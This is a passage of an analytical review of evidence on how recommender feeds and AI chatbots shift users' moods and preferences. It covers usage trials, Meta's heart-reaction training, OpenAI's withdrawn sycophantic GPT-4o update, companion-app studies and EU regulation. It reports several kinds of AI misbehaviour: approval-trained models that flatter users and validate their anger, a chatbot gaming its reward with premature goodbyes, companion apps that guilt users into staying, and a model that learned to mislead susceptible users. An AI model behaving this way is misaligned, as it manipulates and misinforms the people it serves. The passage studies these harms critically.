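The bonus b made a reminder more likely to appear but did not guarantee it. The app removed the bonus for each user after showing them one reminder.

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) compared 100,000 users from the campaign group with 100,000 others. During the campaign, 18.5% of the first group and 2.3% of the second received a reminder in their feeds. In the daily data, use between 1 and 5 a.m. rose by 14.75% across the whole campaign group, and overall use rose by 2.18%. The weekly data in the next table give slightly lower figures for the campaign and show how the effect faded.

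| Change compared with other users | Campaign week | 1 week later | 4 weeks later | 8 weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use between 1 and 5 a.m. | +13.8% | +6.9% | +5.0% | +3.6% |
| Overall use | +2.1% | +0.9% | +0.9% | No clear effect |

The bonus put a reminder in front of only about one user in six, so the effect on those users must have been much larger than the average. Luo and colleagues estimate that their late-night use rose by about 93% during the campaign. Late-night use fell slightly among people who hadn't used the app at night in the week before, so they may have responded as the company intended, but that result could easily be chance.

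Luo and colleagues argue that, before the campaign, the app underestimated how much some users liked celebrity videos. Because it showed those users few such videos, it collected too little evidence to change its recommendations. The reminders made the app show them celebrity content, they watched it, and the app then showed them more of this and related material. In this account, the campaign led to preference discovery and did not change the users' tastes.

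Their model measures how well a feed suits a user as:

match = 1 − (θ − λ)²

Here θ is the share of the feed that the user wants one kind of video to fill, and λ is the share it actually fills. The user watches more when the two shares match more closely. In one example, θ is 0.9 and the app raises λ from 0.5 to 0.85. The match improves from 0.84 to 0.9975, so viewing rises.

But a change in taste can give the same result. Suppose θ started at 0.6 and seeing more of the videos raised it to 0.9. With λ again going from 0.5 to 0.85, the match improves from 0.99 to 0.9975. The gain is smaller, but the app would still record more celebrity videos in the feed and more viewing. Luo and colleagues keep θ fixed throughout, so they assume the taste existed before the campaign and can't test whether the campaign created it.

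### An old taste, a new taste or a habit

The best evidence against a new taste for celebrity content is the share of recommended videos that people played. If the campaign had made users keener on celebrities, that share should have risen more for celebrity-related videos than for others. The app did recommend more videos from categories related to celebrity entertainment, and the link was strong. But the share that people played rose in almost every category, and it did not rise reliably more in the related ones (p = 0.23).

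This is some evidence against a new taste for celebrities in particular, but it is not conclusive, because the share of offered videos that a user plays also depends on what the app offers. Suppose a viewer plays five of the ten celebrity videos she is offered. She then becomes keener on celebrities, so the app offers her twenty, including some weaker ones, and she plays ten. She still plays half of what she is offered, even though her taste has grown.

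Luo and colleagues also predicted that the campaign would affect celebrity recommendations most for users who already saw a moderate amount of celebrity content, because the app had the most to learn about them. The estimates follow that pattern, with relative increases of 1.1% and 1.7% in the two middle groups and almost none among the heaviest viewers. But the differences between groups are too uncertain to support the prediction.

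The feed also changed very little. Celebrity videos rose from 2.03% of recommendations to about 2.06% during the campaign. Even if the change was confined to the one user in six whom the bonus reached, their share would have risen only to about 2.2%. Games rose more, from 3.92% to 4.07%. It is hard to see how changes this small could nearly double someone's late-night viewing, unless the app also became much better at picking videos within each category. Luo and colleagues suggest that it did, but they infer this from the general rise in the share of videos played.

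Habit could explain the same rise. Someone who stays up watching for a week may find it easier to do so the next week, whatever is on. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) studied this in *Digital Addiction*, a randomised trial in which they paid some people for a limited time to use social media less. These people kept using it less after the payments stopped, which suggests that social media is habit-forming. Other participants could limit their own future screen time, and this reduced their use. People who expected to be happy with their future choices would have had little reason to restrict them, so the result suggests a self-control problem.

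The payments changed how much people used their phones but left the feeds unchanged, so the trial can't show that a recommender creates habits. It does show that a temporary change in use can affect later use. After the sleep campaign, the effect on late-night use faded by about 9% a week from the first week to the eighth, much as a weakening habit might. A stable taste wouldn't fade, though the app's record of it could if the app gave more weight to newer behaviour.

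Luo and colleagues point out that users didn't watch more live broadcasts, which the short-video recommender doesn't control. This is evidence against a stronger attachment to the app as a whole, but users could have formed a habit of swiping through short videos in bed without watching more live broadcasts. The app kept choosing videos for both groups after the campaign, so the data can't separate changes in the users from changes in the recommender.

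If a habit did form, it would count as a preference shift, even if people liked the videos no more than they used to.

It is also unclear whether users were better off. Luo and colleagues describe the later feed as a better match for what people wanted, but they judge this by how much people watched, which would also be high for content that is hard to stop watching. They didn't measure sleep or regret, and they accept that the effect on welfare is an open question. The company had started the campaign because it considered this late-night viewing unhealthy.

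### Which trials measured mood and which measured preference

| Study | Length | Measure of feeling | Measure of preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kramer and colleagues | One week | Emotional words in people's own posts | None |
| Milli and colleagues | One survey | Emotions after each tweet | Whether people wanted such tweets |
| Khambatta and colleagues | One session | Enjoyment of one article | Choice to read, and predicted actual and ideal preferences |
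| Barua and colleagues | Ten days | None, apart from ratings of the session | Lists that users wrote and revised |
| Stray and colleagues | Six months | Well-being | Attitudes to parties, and time on each platform |
| Luo and colleagues | Nine weeks | None | Viewing only |

None of these studies measured both mood and taste in media over time. Milli and colleagues asked about feelings and wants, but only once, and the feelings were brief reactions to single tweets. Stray and colleagues came closest, since they surveyed people up to three times about their well-being and political attitudes. But their surveys were too far apart to follow a mood that lasts an evening, and they asked about political parties instead of what people would choose to watch or read. The new rankings were still running at the time of the last survey, so it isn't known whether the change in attitudes lasted after the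 rankings ended.

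## Trials and usage data from conversational assistants

A feed can only choose among existing posts and videos, but an assistant writes each reply for one person, so its developer can train it on how people react to its words. Tencent's RLVER trained a model on the emotion scores of simulated users, while Meta has trained on the reactions of real users.

### Training on heart reactions

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a reply to give it a heart. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta turned those hearts into a reward for training the chatbot. This is the clearest published case of mood as a target in a live product, although a heart records a brief reaction to one message rather than a mood.

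Meta used heart reactions as its signal, though it could have used others, such as a thumbs-up or a return visit the next day. Han and colleagues wanted a signal that was plentiful, clearly positive or negative, and linked to long-term satisfaction. They admit that the choice often starts with "vibes". Only about one reply in a thousand gets a heart, but Meta AI writes so many replies that this is enough. Hearts are concentrated in chats about companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and people often use them to end a conversation warmly.

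The researchers collected a million replies, selected so that a tenth had received a heart. They trained a small language model on these to estimate how likely a reply was to get a heart, given its text and up to ten turns of conversation. They then used this reward model to train a larger chatbot. The chatbot wrote four replies to each prompt, and training made it more likely to write replies like the one the reward model rated most likely to get a heart. Separate reward models for helpfulness and safety had weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The weight on hearts was 0 in the baseline version, 0.1 in a "moderate" one and 0.3 in an "aggressive" one.

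Meta randomly assigned users to the three versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts.

| Version | Weight on hearts | Hearts per million replies | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | About 1,000 | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | About 1,097 (+9.7%) | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | About 1,280 (+28%) | −16% | 2.8% |

The moderate version's gain is uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 7 to 187 extra hearts per million replies, and the interval should probably be wider, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one person may send many. The aggressive version's gain is much clearer. Safety scores fell by similar amounts in both versions.

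Replies became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, but hardly changed in length. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The chatbot also began saying goodbye too early, with phrases like "Bye! Sending Love!" In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get a heart, because people tend to give hearts at the end of a chat. The aggressive version sometimes answered gibberish with repeated farewells.

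Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions. In one of Han and colleagues' examples, a user says their day is going badly. The baseline reply asks what is on their mind, while the reply more likely to get a heart tells them that tough times are temporary and offers a list of resources. The user might like the second reply more, but it gives them less chance to explain what is wrong.

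### Hearts and return visits

Han and colleagues justify using hearts partly by their link with retention, which they define as using Meta AI again 8 to 14 days after the first day. When the share of replies a person hearted on the first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds of returning were 8% higher. They adjusted for how much people used the chatbot that day, but the link doesn't show that replies that earn hearts make people return, because people who are in a good mood or who like chatbots may both give more hearts and come back more often.

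Even if it did, the effect here would be tiny. The aggressive version raised the share of hearted replies by 0.028 percentage points. If the odds of returning rise by 8% for every ten points, that increase would raise them by about 0.02%. The live test compared hearts but not retention, which Han and colleagues leave as a signal for future work. Retention is also a form of engagement and has the same weaknesses as a measure of satisfaction.

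Another team at Meta later concluded that predicted reactions were unsuitable as a direct reward. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict hearts, thumbs and whether users would keep talking to AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They found that people often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, and that the predictions depended too much on the user's earlier satisfaction and too little on the latest reply. This resembles the case in Carroll and colleagues' model where a compliment before the rating screen raises the score of a weak programme. Nie and colleagues kept two of the predictors, but only to help select training examples.

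The developers aimed to increase engagement. In week-long tests, seven of the eight versions they released improved on the previous version, by up to 8.8% on one measure and 19.4% on another. The share of replies with positive sentiment also rose from about 45% to 60% over the whole project, so a chatbot can become more cheerful even when its developers don't make that the goal.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

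On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after the release.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward that had been limiting sycophancy. The company calls this an early assessment, and the assessment doesn't show how much of the problem came from the added reward.

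According to OpenAI's account of its testing, the model did well in automated evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' response, and later called this "the wrong call". The trial with users couldn't easily have caught the problem, because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI had added the same signal to the training, so the model had already learned to win the kind of approval that the trial measured.

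In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. In a fuller account that followed on 2 May, it promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when user tests looked good.

Users seem to like newer models at least as much as older ones. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), participants preferred OpenAI's later GPT-5.2 to GPT-4o, and chose it for a future task 5.6 percentage points more often. That could reflect greater ability as much as a better manner. But participants also found versions made more sycophantic slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary models.

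Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, seem to find the opposite. They had 500 people discuss a personal matter with three unlabelled assistants. One agreed with the user, one stayed neutral and one challenged the user's views. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the agreeable one. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging one more often praised its objective advice.

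Both results could be right if people like some agreement but not a great deal. A neutral assistant that never takes the user's side offers less agreement than most people want when they talk about their troubles, while an ordinary commercial model may already offer enough. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* similarly suggests that companies have already adjusted their models to users' tastes. But those tastes concern how a conversation feels, and people may want something else from advice when they look back on it.

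### Short-term benefits

Schöne, Salecha and colleagues tested four chatbots on 2,922 people in *Structured AI Dialogues Can Increase Happiness and Meaning in Life*. Each chatbot led the user through an exercise from research on happiness: savouring a good experience, expressing gratitude to a friend or relative, reflecting on what gives life meaning, or retelling one's life as a hero's journey. Compared with a control chatbot, all four improved mood, life satisfaction and sense of meaning, and reduced anxiety and depressed mood.

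Because the control group also used a chatbot, this is good evidence that the exercises had an effect beyond that of talking to a machine. It doesn't show that the exercises needed a chatbot, since a worksheet might have worked too. The gains were short-term, and Schöne and colleagues warn that their results don't apply to all emotional support from AI. The chatbots also increased interest in seeing a human therapist, including among people who had been unwilling to see one. So an assistant can improve someone's mood without drawing them away from other people.

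Unstructured complaining may also help. In an experiment by Hu (2026), in *Emotional Support through AI*, 279 people vented either to what they knew was an AI or to what they thought was a human. Stress and loneliness fell by similar amounts in both groups. Because all the replies came from an AI, the experiment tested the effect of people's beliefs about the listener and can't show whether AI replies are as good as human ones. Both groups vented, so putting the complaint into words may account for most of the improvement.

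### A month of daily conversations

In a much longer trial, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* reports the trial, which randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they chose. A personal prompt might ask for help reflecting on what the participant was most grateful for, and a non-personal one might be about how history shaped modern technology.

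In the first version of the paper, Fang and colleagues reported several differences between the groups. For example, people who used either voice ended the month slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than those who typed. The abstract of the revised version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions. The earlier differences were evidently no longer significant after reanalysis, so they are weak grounds for preferring one kind of chatbot.

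The results for amount of use were more consistent. People averaged 5.3 minutes of use a day, with individual averages ranging from 1 minute to nearly 28. Those who used the assistant more ended the month lonelier, saw less of other people, and scored higher on emotional dependence and problematic use, even after the researchers adjusted for earlier scores on the same measures. Amount of use was most strongly linked to emotional dependence.

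But participants chose how long to talk. A breakup in the second week, for example, might have led someone both to talk to ChatGPT more and to feel lonelier at the end, and a measure of loneliness taken at the start wouldn't account for that. The trial also had no group without a chatbot. Participants as a whole became slightly less lonely and socialised less, and Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

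Records of use over longer periods are even harder to interpret. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied 3,451 Reddit users who wrote "my Replika" when discussing the companion chatbot Replika. It compared what they wrote in the year before and the year after their first post in a Replika forum with the posts of similar users elsewhere on the site. After that first post, the Replika users expressed more emotion and wrote more about other people, but they also wrote more about loneliness and suicidal thoughts. A bereavement could lead someone both to try Replika and to write about loneliness. The forum may also have encouraged people to describe feelings they already had.

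*Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained AI companionship to less contact with people and, through that, to lower well-being. This is plausible, but people whose friends have drifted away may also turn to an AI companion because they already have less contact.

### Liking and wanting

Addiction researchers distinguish liking something from wanting it. The two usually go together, but a person can keep craving cigarettes they no longer enjoy. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested whether a relationship-seeking assistant can produce a mild version of this gap between wanting and liking.

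The researchers located a direction in the internal activity of Meta's Llama 3.1 model that corresponds to relationship-seeking behaviour, such as humour, simulated emotion and interest in the user. Adding this direction to the activity made the model warmer, and subtracting it made the model more formal. They scaled the direction by a multiplier, λ, which ranged from −1 for the coldest version to +1 for the warmest.

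For four weeks, 2,028 British adults talked every weekday to one of five versions of an assistant that differed in warmth, about either personal matters or politics. After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a scale of 0 to 100. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. About half of the change came from people liking the warm versions less, and half from people liking the cold ones more. Moderately warm versions were the most popular, which fits the idea that people like some agreement but not too much.

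Kirk and colleagues measured wanting by asking people each week how sad they felt when the conversations ended. This "separation distress" was 6 points higher with the warm versions. It rose over the month in every group, slightly faster with the warm versions. Most of the rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose access, so it could reflect either the beginning of dependence or ordinary sadness about losing access.

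The researchers also sorted people by whether their liking and wanting rose or fell. For 23.0%, wanting rose while liking fell, which the researchers treat as a signal of dependency. But their figures imply that wanting rose for about 68% of people and liking fell for about 41%, so about 28% would have shown this combination if the two changes were unrelated. Because the observed share was lower than that, the 23% figure on its own is not strong evidence of dependence.

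The comparison between randomly assigned groups is more persuasive. For every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more showed the pattern. Kirk and colleagues also compared people who discussed personal matters with a warm version to people who discussed politics with a cold one, and found about one more for every 11. They tested only for an increase, which makes it easier to reach statistical significance, and the result for warmth alone (p = 0.025) would be borderline in an ordinary two-sided test.

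### Better moods without better health

Kirk and colleagues' participants also rated their mood before and after every conversation. Conversations with the warm versions left people feeling about 2.5 points more positive on a 100-point scale than conversations with the cold ones, but the difference shrank over the weeks. After a month, the groups didn't differ detectably in depression, anxiety, loneliness or general well-being.

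The topic of conversation mattered more. People who discussed personal matters relied on the assistant more than those who discussed politics, for example by wanting to bring problems to it between sessions, and the gap grew from 7 points in the first week to 10 in the fourth. At the end, their emotional health was slightly worse than that of the politics group, by 0.06 standard deviations. A third group had only one conversation, at the start of the month. Compared with that group, people who discussed personal matters were no worse off, and those who discussed politics were a little better off. This suggests that personal conversations did no direct harm, but that people who had them missed a possible benefit. This comparison is less reliable, however, because the researchers didn't randomly assign people to the month-long trial or the single conversation.

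An assistant can therefore improve someone's mood each night while they come to rely on it more and their health stays the same. A developer who trained on ratings from first conversations would choose the warm version and overestimate how much people would keep enjoying it. OpenAI said it had relied too much on this kind of feedback, and Meta's hearts have the same weakness.

### Reliance and preference

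A person can rely on an assistant without preferring it. The nurse may talk to one every night because her friends are asleep when her shift ends, and still choose a friend whenever one is free. If she instead came to find friends hard work and turned to the assistant even when they were awake, that would be a preference shift if it lasted. Minutes of use can't distinguish these cases, and questionnaires about dependence do so only partly.

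Much of the evidence on agreeable advice concerns reliance. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that people who discussed a conflict with a sycophantic assistant were less willing to make amends than people who used a less agreeable one. They also trusted the assistant more, rated its answers more highly and said they were more likely to use it again. They stated that last intention right after a pleasing conversation, so it may reflect only an existing preference for being told they are right.

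The agreeable assistant mentioned the other person in the conflict less often, which might explain the reluctance to make amends. However, in a study of 1,099 people by Ibrahim and colleagues, one conversation with a sycophantic assistant didn't make participants blame the other person more or consider that person's point of view less.

Companion apps can also prolong a conversation without changing anyone's preferences. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), researchers had a GPT model pose as a user of six apps, including Character.ai and Talkie, and, after four replies, say it was leaving. They collected 200 responses from each app and sorted the manipulative ones into six types. Some of these responses implied that leaving would hurt the companion, while others pressed the user with questions or ignored the goodbye.

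Meta's chatbot, which was trained to earn heart reactions, had the opposite fault of saying goodbye to people who wanted to keep talking. Users tend to give hearts at the end of a chat, so a reward for hearts would favour ending it, while a reward for time spent would favour prolonging it. The audit of farewells examined only what the apps wrote, so it can't show that the six companies trained them for longer chats.

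Ibrahim and colleagues came closer to measuring preference in a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans. They assigned people to discuss personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, or to use none. Each week, participants who used an assistant rated separately how inclined they were to take a problem to it and to friends and family. They still favoured people, but the gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic assistant than with the neutral one. This difference appeared early and lasted throughout the trial, so it doesn't look like a preference that built up gradually.

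Users of the sycophantic assistant were also less satisfied with their real social lives than users of the neutral one (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70), although they spent just as much time with other people. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that effortless understanding from an assistant makes human conversation seem worse by comparison. If so, the assistant changed the standard by which people judged their friends. But the effect is small. A randomly chosen user of the sycophantic assistant would be less satisfied than a randomly chosen user of the neutral one about 56% of the time.

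### Choosing whom to talk to

In two experiments reported in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), people recalled an emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or with a stranger. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a five-minute text chat with one or the other, regardless of their preference. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other.

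People rated the AI above the human only if they had asked for it. Another language model scored the AI's replies as equally empathetic whether or not people had asked for it, so the difference seems to have come from what people wanted and expected. This qualifies many earlier results in which AI support scored higher than human support.

Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. Shi and colleagues take this as evidence that talking to AI makes people more willing to choose it again. But the numbers in each group imply that about 68% of the AI group had preferred an AI before the conversation, so that share hardly changed. In the human group, the share fell from about 62% to 45.5%. The wording of the question changed slightly, and neither experiment included people who had no conversation.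 Still, most of the gap seems to come from people finding a stranger better company than they had feared. After talking to a human, participants rated human listeners as much less judgmental than they had expected.

The month-long results are stronger evidence of a move towards AI. Shi and colleagues used data from the 981-person trial by MIT and OpenAI. Before and after the trial, participants said whether they would choose to discuss personal issues with an AI and, separately, with a human.

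| Assigned topic | Would choose AI: before | After | Would choose a human: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Free choice | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |

All participants talked to the same company's chatbot for a month, so familiarity with ChatGPT can't explain why only some groups changed. They could choose both an AI and a human, so the rise in interest in AI didn't automatically cause the fall in the last column. Most participants still wanted to talk to people.

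The two groups already differed before the trial began, which weakens the comparison. The personal group was 11 points more willing to choose an AI than the non-personal group, a gap that random assignment would rarely produce between groups of about 330. Shi and colleagues adjusted for each person's first answer and still found a clear difference, but the adjustment doesn't explain why the groups started so far apart.

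Fang and colleagues' revised abstract reports no significant effect of topic on loneliness or emotional dependence in these same people. A month of personal conversations seems to have changed whom people said they would talk to without detectably changing how dependent they felt, so a company that monitored only dependence could miss a change in preference.

The change may still have been preference discovery. Someone who had never discussed a family quarrel with ChatGPT may have tried it and found it helpful. The short experiments offer some support for this. After talking to an AI, people who had wanted a human rated its emotional support about as highly as people who asked for an AI had expected to. Preference discovery would explain the growing interest in AI better than the falling interest in humans, because people learned nothing new about their friends from the month of chats.

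People whose chatbot validated their feelings more often were more likely to choose an AI at the end, and those whose chatbot expressed more empathy were less likely to choose a human. The chatbots' responses may have influenced these choices, but people who share more problems also get more validation, and they may have been moving towards AI anyway.

Kirk and colleagues found a similar change in people's intentions. A month with a warm version raised people's desire for future AI companionship by about 6 points out of 100, compared with a cold version. A single conversation had no detectable effect a month later. Like Shi and colleagues, they asked at the end of the month of conversations, before any washout period. Neither team recorded whom people later confided in.

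At least one trial followed people after it ended. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, describes a trial in which researchers assigned 183 people to either chat with an AI companion or play word games every day for 21 days. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or on relationships with other people. Four weeks after the trial, the researchers found that the word games had been more habit-forming than the companion.

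## Company documents, laws and regulators' findings

Outside researchers can rarely test a company's live system, so much of what the public knows about emotional targeting comes from leaked files, patents, sales announcements and regulators' cases. Leaked files and patents suggest what a company thinks it can do, and sales announcements what it intends to do. Legally required reports contain what the company must disclose, which may be much less than it knows.

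### Facebook's document on insecure teenagers

In 2017 the newspaper *The Australian* obtained a 23-page internal Facebook document about young users. According to BuzzFeed News' *Facebook Created A Report That Described How Advertisers Could Target Insecure Teenagers*, Facebook could work out when people as young as 14 felt "anxious", "useless" or a "failure" from what they posted and whom they interacted with. Advertisers could then reach them when they needed "a confidence boost".

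SiliconANGLE's *Report reveals Facebook document that could help advertisers target insecure kids* (2017) notes that Facebook confirmed the document was real. But in a public statement, the company denied offering tools for targeting people by emotional state. It described the work as a researcher's analysis of anonymous, aggregated data, meant to help marketers understand how people express themselves, and said nobody had used it to target advertisements.

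The document is good evidence that some staff thought Facebook could detect these moods and that advertisers would be interested, but weaker evidence that the detection worked, since people who write for advertisers have a reason to exaggerate. Facebook's denial of individual targeting doesn't rule out ads timed to a group's mood. If aggregated data showed that teenagers tend to feel low on Sunday evenings, an advertiser could buy ads for those hours. Only the claim that nobody used the analysis for advertising would exclude this, and outsiders can't check it.

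### A patent on emotion in the voice

In February 2018, Spotify applied for a US patent on choosing content based on the sound of a user's voice, and received it in January 2021. According to *Spotify working on algorithm that knows when you’re sad or angry* (Smith, 2021), the system would use intonation, stress and rhythm to decide whether the speaker was happy, angry, afraid, sad or neutral. It could also infer gender, age and accent.

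Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify’s latest invention monitors your speech, determines your emotional state* gives the patent's title as "Identification of taste attributes from an audio signal". That title groups a passing emotion with taste.

Tom's Guide's *Spotify wants to know your 'emotional state' for music recommendations* describes Spotify's voice patent as detailing the company's plans, but a patent can't show what a company plans to do. A US applicant has to describe an invention well enough for a skilled person to build it, but need not have built it, and the patent office doesn't measure how accurately the invention detects sadness. Companies also patent ideas to block rivals or keep an option open. Spotify told the campaign group Access Now in 2021 that it had never used the technology in a product and had no plans to. Its reply didn't cover guessing moods from skips and playlists.

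### Advertisements after emotional peaks

YouTube's Peak Points is closer to deployment, because Google announced it to advertisers as a product. It uses the Gemini model to find the "most meaningful" moments in popular videos and place advertisements there, according to Google's *Here's what YouTube announced during its annual Brandcast event* (2025). 9to5Google's *YouTube will use Gemini to insert ads* describes a demonstration in which the advertisement comes directly after a marriage proposal.

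Google's pitch is about engagement. The trade publication Social Media Today describes the chosen moments as emotional peaks and reports the criticism that viewers may be more susceptible to advertising then. That is plausible, but Google's announcement isn't evidence for it. After watching a proposal, a viewer might feel more favourable towards a jeweller or be annoyed at the interruption.

Peak Points also analyses the video, not the viewer, so someone who finds the proposal embarrassing gets the advertisement at the same moment as someone who cries at it. A company can therefore time advertisements to emotional moments without estimating any viewer's mood, which makes the practice harder to regulate under laws about emotion recognition.

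### The European ban on harmful manipulation

The EU's AI Act has banned some manipulation by AI since February 2025. To show a breach of Article 5(1)(a), a regulator would have to establish that:

- the system used subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques;
- these had the aim or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision;
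- the person took a decision that they would not otherwise have taken;
- this caused significant harm, or was reasonably likely to.

Proving the third element, like proving a preference shift, requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise, but here the comparison is between decisions rather than tastes. An app that gets the nurse to take out a ruinous loan at midnight could breach the ban even if her preferences are the same the next morning. Gradually replacing her taste for thrillers with a taste for soothing clips probably wouldn't breach it, because an evening of clips is hard to call significant harm and, once her tastes have changed, each choice is one she wants to make. On Farina's account, by contrast, hiding the reasons for an influence can be enough to make it manipulative.

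An effect is enough to meet the second element, so the regulator needn't prove that the company wanted to distort anyone's behaviour. But the wording alone doesn't make clear when a technique that nobody designed is "purposefully" manipulative. For example, the model that Williams and colleagues trained on approval learned by trial and error to mislead susceptible users.

Article 5(1)(b) of the EU AI Act separately bans harmful exploitation of vulnerabilities that come from age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The list doesn't include low mood, so the ban might not protect an adult who feels worthless, though it could protect a teenager because of their age.

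### Which guesses about mood count as emotion recognition

The AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers emotions or intentions from biometric data. The law firm Freshfields counts facial expressions and typing patterns as biometric data. According to CMS, another law firm, the European Commission's guidelines exclude systems that infer emotions from written text alone. If a nurse types that her shift was dreadful, the definition covers an assistant that infers sadness from the rhythm of her typing, but not one that infers it only from her words.

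Clicks, skips and viewing histories probably fall outside the Act's definition of biometric data too, though this is arguable because the definition includes behavioural characteristics. Shi and Marini's shopping tool measured how long people held down keys as well as how often they clicked. A company with a similar tool might fall outside the definition if it stopped measuring key presses, perhaps with little loss of accuracy.

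The guidelines also exclude physical states such as pain and fatigue, according to Inside Global Tech (2025). So a television that detected tiredness in the nurse's voice wouldn't count as recognising an emotion, although she may be least able to stop watching when tired.

Even systems that meet the definition are mostly legal. The outright ban on inferring emotions applies only in workplaces and schools, and at work it protects employees but not customers. For example, a call centre is allowed to use voice recognition to track its customers' emotions, according to Inside Global Tech.

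The EU postponed some of the Act's duties in an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026, as the law firm Cooley reports. The duties to inform people stayed on schedule, according to Cobalt, also a law firm. The position in December 2026 is:

| Rule in the AI Act | Applies from | Effect on a mood-aware system |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on harmful manipulation | February 2025 | Covers any source of information about mood |
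| Ban on inferring emotions at work and school | February 2025 | Biometric data only, with medical and safety exceptions |
| Duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI | August 2026 | Covers assistants, unless it is obvious |
| Duty to tell people about emotion recognition | August 2026 | Biometric data only |
| High-risk duties for emotion recognition | December 2027 | Biometric data only |

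A regulator enforcing the fourth rule would have to prove that the system inferred emotions from biometric data and that nobody told the people exposed to it. It wouldn't have to prove how the system used the inference or whether it changed people's tastes. Systems that these rules don't cover may still break others, and Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* mentions the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

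### What TikTok disclosed about repeated content

Article 34 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest platforms to assess the risks their services create, including how their recommenders contribute. Article 35 requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks. A regulator can therefore act against a platform for an inadequate assessment without proving that a feed harmed any particular person.

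According to *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026), TikTok acknowledges in its 2025 risk report that recommendations based on past engagement may narrow what people see, and that repetition may affect well-being even when every video follows the rules. TikTok's main remedy is "dispersion", which breaks up runs of similar videos on sensitive themes. The company doesn't disclose how much repetition it allows.

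TikTok rates the risk that remains after its safeguards as medium, based partly on how many videos it removed for breaking its policies on self-harm and dangerous challenges. Isola points out that dispersion applies to videos TikTok has no reason to remove, so the number of removals can't show whether people are still being shown repeated videos on the same theme. TikTok also evaluates its user controls by how many people adopt them, not by whether they work.

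TikTok may have better evidence. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, cites a Bloomberg report on an internal TikTok review. According to that report, TikTok withheld changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects from a control group of about 10% of its users. The group included a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. This doesn't show that the changes would have saved him. But if TikTok chose the group at random, it could compare what users with and without the changes later sought out, the kind of comparison outsiders lack.

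### The Commission's findings against TikTok and Meta

On 6 November 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had neither properly assessed nor reduced the harm from its "For You" feed. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* cites repeated videos about sadness, isolation and body image. According to Martin, investigators obtained internal documents and analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists. They deliberately chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules.

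The Commission's complaint is partly that TikTok's feed confuses mood with taste. Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026) quotes the press release as saying that when someone keeps watching distressing videos, the algorithm "interprets these interactions as positive signs of interest". If someone watches sad videos for a fortnight because she is sad, the feed may treat them as one of her regular interests. The Commission also found that pressing "not interested" may not change the feed enough, because viewing time outweighs the user's stated choice.

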